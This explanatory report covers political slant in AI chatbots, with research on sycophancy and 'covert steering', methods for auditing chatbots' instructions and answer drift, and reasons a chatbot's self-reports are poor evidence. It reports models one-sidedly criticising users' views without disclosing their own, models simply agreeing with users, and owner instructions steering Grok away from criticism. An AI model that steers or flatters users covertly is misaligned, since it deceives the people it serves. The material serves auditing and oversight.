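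The two scores can separate the model's influence from the user's. Suppose a model that favours cancelling student debt scores +3 when advising a user who agrees and +1 when advising one who doesn't. The average, 2, measures the influence of the model's own position, and half the difference, 1, measures how far the reply followed the user. A model that agreed with everybody would score +4 and −4, giving 0 for its own influence and 4 for the user's.

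When the researchers asked for an argument for a stated side, all six models followed the request almost completely, averaging 3.87 out of 4, and showed almost no sign of their own position. They would therefore pass a paired test like Anthropic's. When a user asked for help deciding, the models became less responsive to the user and their own positions began to show.

The models differed most clearly on public policy. GPT-5.6 Terra and the open-weight models Ministral and Qwen largely agreed with the user. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse usually gave no verdict, and Grok 4.6 argued for its own position. Agreeing with users is hardly a safe alternative to steering them, because a user who always hears the case for what they already think may become more confident without learning anything.

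Across all the subjects, which also included moral dilemmas, manners and software, replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when the model favoured the other side, and 16% when it agreed with the user. In 85% of the critical replies, the model did not disclose that it held a view. Sonnet disclosed this in 42% of its critical replies, and Grok in 1%.

The researchers call this covert steering. The term fairly describes a reply that makes one option look worse without saying so, but it fits Grok less well. Grok gave a verdict in nearly every reply, so users could see that it disagreed with them, even though it did not present the verdict as an opinion. The pooled figures also overstate political steering, because models steered users most on moral questions and were most neutral on policy.

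To check whether a forced choice invents an opinion the model doesn't otherwise have, the researchers examined the internal activity of the three open-weight models. Ministral followed users' political leanings almost perfectly, yet a simple classifier using its internal activity could identify, with 88% accuracy against a baseline of 53%, the side Ministral itself had picked. In two of the three models, altering the relevant activity reversed the advice. The position was evidently present before the model wrote its reply and could affect what it wrote.

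The study tested models, not people, so it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Together with the persuasion experiments, it suggests that a model's slant could plausibly change users' opinions, but a model that subtly favours an answer is likely to have less effect than one instructed to argue for it.

### What slant can prove about intent

Testing a chatbot's answers can show that it leans politically and sometimes where the lean comes from, but not whether anyone intended it. GPT-6.1 Sol preferred Democrats without web access, so the preference came from its training. OpenAI might have intended this, but left-leaning training text and human raters with similar views could also have produced it unintentionally. The company says it wants objectivity, and Convovo found no instruction to favour Democrats.

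Grok's preference for Republicans raises more suspicion because Musk had complained repeatedly about its left-wing answers and has spent heavily on Republican candidates. Those facts supply a motive but don't show that xAI told Grok to choose Republicans. Grok's use of the New York Times when answering other questions is evidence against a general order to read conservative sites. If xAI disclosed the 1,240 extra tokens and they contained political instructions, they would be evidence of intent, like the evidence users found in Grok's system prompt in February 2025.

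The size of a slant also doesn't show whether someone steered the chatbot. Ordinary training can produce a very strong lean, while an owner may change a single answer about himself without affecting the political average. Truth Social chose its chatbot's sources, and the chatbot's answers still leaned left. A neutral score can't rule out steering either, since none of these tests would detect an instruction to ignore criticism of one company's owner unless somebody asked about him.

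## How a user can check a claim of objectivity

The word "objective" is too vague to test directly. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that political neutrality has no clear definition, which is why political scientists avoid the term "political bias". A user will learn more from narrower questions that have checkable answers. For example, anyone can ask a chatbot about its owner, and half an hour of such questions may expose a fault that a general political test would miss.

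| Question | Where to look | An answer that should raise doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chatbot, and who built its model? | Company filings, the site's terms, news reports | The owner has a stake in subjects that users ask about |
| What law binds its answers? | The country's AI, media and speech laws | The law demands loyalty to certain values or punishes criticism |
| Has the owner published its instructions? | The developer's documentation or code page | No system prompt, or one older than the current model |
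| Which sources does it retrieve? | The links beside its answers | The same few outlets every time, or outlets the owner controls |
| Does the owner disclose government requests? | Transparency reports | No figures and no policy on such requests |
| Who has tested it? | Studies that publish their questions and data | Only the owner, or nobody |

A user can usually look up who owns a chatbot and which laws apply to it, but its instructions are harder to find. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compared nine leading AI companies on evidence up to early June, found that only Anthropic and xAI published their chatbots' system prompts. xAI had last updated its collection in December 2025, two months before Musk announced Grok 4.20, so the prompts for newer versions may be missing. OpenAI publishes no system prompts, but it publishes a rulebook of about 28,000 words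 for its models' behaviour. A user who gets a strange answer can check whether it breaks those rules.

Most developers also reveal little about their training data, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 23 of 30 AI agents came with no safety test results from outside testers, though the study did not look for political tests. Secrecy is so common that a missing answer is not evidence of steering, but it means users have only the owner's word that the chatbot is objective.

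### A half-hour check

The user should open a new chat for each question, turn off the chatbot's memory, and save every reply with its date and the name of the model. The questions should not hint at the user's politics. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that a model's score on a political bias test may partly reflect how it adapts to the person who seems to be asking. The questions should also resemble those of ordinary users, because a provider that recognises a test could handle it differently. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends this precaution for its own test, which is designed to catch providers that secretly substitute a different model.

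The best first questions are about settled facts that embarrass the chatbot's owner. A user could ask America.gov whether the House of Representatives ever impeached Donald Trump, or ask Grok whether its system prompt ever included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk of spreading misinformation, which xAI has confirmed. Three such facts are enough if the user pairs each with a similar fact about someone else, such as Bill Clinton's impeachment. A false answer or a refusal shows that the chatbot is unreliable on that subject. If it answers correctly about Clinton but not about Trump, it is also treating the two men differently. These results don't prove intent, since the model may have little training data about a recent event, or a broad filter on politics may have blocked one question but not the other.

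The user can then make the same request about two politicians or parties, changing only the name. A protest flyer or a rude limerick works better than an assessment, because two leaders with different records may deserve different assessments. The request should say where the user lives, so that the chatbot has no reason to refuse on the grounds that a foreign speech law could put someone in danger. Five attempts for each name are enough to reveal a large difference. A chatbot that keeps refusing for one name and complying for the other is not even-handed on that task, but the user can't tell from the replies whether a company rule, a law or the training text is responsible.

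Asking the three embarrassing questions again in a second language can reveal a contradiction. If the chatbot gives opposite answers about a settled fact, one of them must be wrong. This check doesn't work for opinions, because they often change with the language anyway. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) used a voting-advice quiz to compare models with German political parties, and found that the language of the conversation affected the models' political views. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight open models in 14 languages and found that the phrasing of the instructions and the format of the answers mattered as well. A contradiction may come from the text available in each language, a filter that covers only one language, or a bad translation of the question.

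When a chatbot cites sources, a user can open them and check who published each page and whether it supports the sentence beside it. If a page is about something else, the link is no evidence for the claim, though the claim may still be true. If the sources all come from the owner's friends, the search was narrow, though not necessarily on purpose, since other outlets may block the chatbot or charge for access. When a government runs both the chatbot and the pages it cites, officials may have rewritten even the pages that support the claim, and the user needs an older copy from a web archive to find out.

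A chatbot from another country can reveal an omission the user would not have noticed. It should have a different owner and run on a different model. Google's Gemini, for example, would be a poor check on America.gov because Gemini partly powers it. A French or Chinese chatbot would be better. When the two chatbots disagree, the user knows where to look further, but not which one is right. Agreement is only mildly reassuring because the models may have learned from much of the same text.

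The user should also ask one of the embarrassing questions ten times, to see how much the replies vary by chance. This brings the whole session to about 35 short questions. The user should repeat the session on another day with exactly the same wording, because a model can change while its name stays the same. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a procedure for auditing the brands that chatbots recommend, reviews research in which ChatGPT's accuracy and style changed under the same version name.

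### Telling a change from chance

Suppose a user asks America.gov about Trump's impeachment ten times on Monday and ten times on Thursday.

| | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 | 0 |
| Thursday | 1 | 9 |

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the day made no difference. In that case, the nine refusals could have fallen anywhere among the 20 replies, and there are 167,960 ways to place them. Only ten of these put all nine on Thursday, and another ten put them all on Monday. The test counts both because the user would have been equally surprised by a change in the other direction. The result, called the two-sided p-value, is 20 divided by 167,960, or about 0.0001, so chance is a very poor explanation for the split.

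Now suppose that refusals rose from four in ten replies on Monday to seven in ten on Thursday. Of the 167,960 possible arrangements, 62,120 are at least as uneven, which gives a p-value of about 0.37. If nothing had changed, a gap at least this large would appear more than a third of the time, so the rise is weak evidence of a change. It doesn't show that the chatbot stayed the same, because ten replies a day are too few to detect a change of that size. With 100 replies a day, a rise from 40 to 70 refusals would give a p-value below 0.0001.

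Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. If a chatbot refuses none of the first ten requests, it must refuse at least five of the second ten for the difference to be significant, because four refusals give a p-value of 0.09. The same test can compare two names on the same day. In the Oversight Board's study, Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and none of the five against Trump, which gives a p-value of about 0.008. But a user who tests 20 different questions should expect an occasional false alarm, and should repeat any surprising result before believing it.

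The calculation works only if each reply is newly generated. America.gov may reuse a stored answer for up to two hours, so nine refusals within ten minutes could be one refusal displayed nine times. If one stored reply supplied all of Monday's results and another supplied all of Thursday's, the user has only one answer and one refusal, and the p-value is 1. Identical wording is a sign that a reply may have been reused. Waiting more than two hours between attempts avoids most of the problem, but the check then takes much longer than half an hour. Asking repeatedly in one conversation causes a similar problem, because the model can read its earlier replies and tends to stay consistent with them.

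Even when a test detects a real change in the answers, it doesn't show who caused it. A new instruction, a change in how America.gov divides questions between its two models, or an update to either model by Google or xAI could produce the same p-value. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even seemingly identical runs can differ because different hardware rounds numbers differently. To find the cause, someone would need the operator's records, or at least a dated announcement that matches the change.

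### An automated version

Refusals are easy to count, but a chatbot can also answer every question and change its emphasis. To detect such changes, *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) adapts a method that other researchers built to find out whether a company was using someone else's system prompt.

For this method, a user asks a chatbot a handful of questions on a topic and collects one batch of replies at the start and another later. Kröger and Barkett used five open questions per topic, such as what role government should play in addressing economic inequality, and asked each several times. A separate program turns each reply into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for replies that have similar meanings. It then averages the lists in each batch and calculates the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and lower as they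 diverge.

Two batches of replies will differ somewhat by chance, so the program pools the replies to each question, then many times over randomly splits them into two new batches and recalculates the similarity. The p-value is the share of these splits in which the batches were at least as dissimilar as the real ones, and a value below 0.05 counts as a change. Fisher's test uses the same reasoning, but this test applies it to the content of the replies instead of a count of refusals.

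To test the method, the researchers compared replies written under different system prompts, and included some pairs with identical prompts to measure false alarms.

| Change to the system prompt | Model | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A religious outlook | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| A religious outlook | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| A religious outlook | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
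| Sympathy for one side of a political controversy | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Sympathy for one side of a political controversy | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Sympathy for one side of a political controversy | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conservative Christian edits to Grok's real prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

The political prompts gave the model a sympathy, often for a conspiracy theory such as the claim that the Moon landing was a hoax, and instructed it to let this influence its answers without saying so. These results are the most impressive because the method caught nearly every change, even though the questions were about general politics and never mentioned the theory. All 37 Grok detections involved the same edited prompt, so that result is narrower than it looks.

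The method's high sensitivity is also its main weakness. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge that even a typing error in the system prompt can produce a detectable difference, so after an alarm the auditor still has to read the replies to see whether they have become more slanted. The researchers tested only changes to the system prompt, and a change in training or search results might be harder to isolate.

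The method can't detect steering that was present from the start, because it treats the first batch of replies as normal. In the Grok experiment, for example, the "neutral" version was xAI's published prompt from July 2025, which included the lines about media bias and political incorrectness that had helped to move many of Grok's answers to the right. An auditor who collected a first batch under that prompt would get no warning until xAI removed the lines, and might then mistake the correction for steering. The half-hour check is better here because it compares answers with known facts and other chatbots' answers, as well as with the chatbot's own earlier ones.

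*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method that costs about a thousandth as much as earlier ones. It requests a single token and records the probabilities the model gave to the possible tokens. Small shifts in the average probabilities can reveal as little as one step of extra training. The method works only where an API discloses those probabilities. Like the previous method, it detects that a model has changed without showing whether its politics have.

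### Why the chatbot is a poor witness

Users have reason to doubt what a chatbot says about its own bias, because a model has no record of why it gave an answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives two more reasons. Asking for an explanation can itself change the answer, and the explanation may be misleading because of the model's own biases or its tendency to agree with users or make things up. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) notes that ChatGPT denies having political preferences, although tests find that it leans left.

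A chatbot's admission that it has hidden instructions is no more reliable than a denial. In July 2025 a user asked Grok 4 Heavy for its system prompt and it refused. When the user suggested that the prompt contained an instruction not to reveal it, Grok answered "Yes". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, first reported this as a retreat from openness, then added that a display fault in the app might be the cause. The user's question was also leading, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, warns that models may be inclined to confirm a suggestion whether or not it is true. A month later, X briefly suspended Grok's account without an official explanation. Grok gave users several conflicting reasons and accused Musk of "censoring me", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension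 after Gaza claims*.

The owner can also write part of what a chatbot says about itself. The Grok 4 prompt reprinted by Kröger and Barkett included instructions to answer questions about Grok's identity or behaviour from its "own knowledge and values", and to avoid searching the web even if users asked it to. xAI had an innocent reason, since such searches had led Grok to call itself "MechaHitler". But the instruction also steered Grok away from what outsiders had written about it.

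*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) found that models could predict their own refusals of harmful requests fairly well overall. But near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable requests, their ability to tell the two apart fell by 40% to 75%. Many political questions are probably near that boundary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that training can correct some errors in how models explain themselves, so their self-descriptions may become more reliable. For now, a user can treat what a chatbot says about itself as a lead to check against its behaviour.

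### What published prompts leave out

A published system prompt is much better evidence than the chatbot's account of itself, especially when the owner keeps the old versions. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compares two Claude prompts and reports a long new section forbidding the model to reproduce lyrics. The section appeared within days of news that music publishers were suing Anthropic, and Willison doubts that this was a coincidence. The dated prompts prove the change but not the reason for it, which remains a strong inference.

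Even Anthropic's published prompts are incomplete. They cover the Claude website and mobile apps, but not Claude Code, Claude Cowork or models that developers reach through the API. Willison also found that Claude could describe rules for ending abusive conversations that were not in the published text. According to Claude, the app adds instructions for features such as memory, file creation and web search. This is a chatbot's description of itself, so it needs support. The rules it described provide some support, as does a 2025 report by Willison, cited by the Future of Life Institute, that the published prompt lacked descriptions of Claude's tools.

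The missing block for web search could matter to a claim of objectivity because it reportedly includes guidelines on searching and citing. A user who read only the published prompt would not know whether those guidelines favoured some sources over others. Nothing suggests that the missing blocks are political. xAI's gap was more serious because its published history lacked a sentence that the company blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts.

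Even a complete published prompt reveals nothing about training or filters, and outsiders have to trust that it is the one in use. They can test this by looking for behaviour that the prompt doesn't explain, as Willison did, but they would miss a hidden instruction about a subject nobody asks about.

### Checks that need an auditor or a regulator

Users can't answer some questions without access to the company's records. An auditor with that access could use the system prompt's edit history to see who approved an instruction and when it appeared. The auditor could also compare copies of the model from before and after post-training to see which stage produced a slant, and read the instructions given to human raters to see what the company rewarded.

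Government requests are the hardest of these to check from outside because a company may have complied by phone or by leaving something out of the training data. A voluntary audit may miss them if the company chooses which files to hand over. A regulator with legal powers can demand the correspondence, though it is a poor judge of requests made by its own government.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to report each covered model's system prompt and the topics it is meant to refuse, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed the code, and xAI has signed the safety and security chapter, which contains this requirement. Meta declined to sign, and DeepSeek and Alibaba have taken no public position. The reports go to the EU's AI Office, not to the public, and the chapter is mainly about severe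 risks such as biological weapons. An official could check the list of refused topics for signs of political steering, but the code does not require this.
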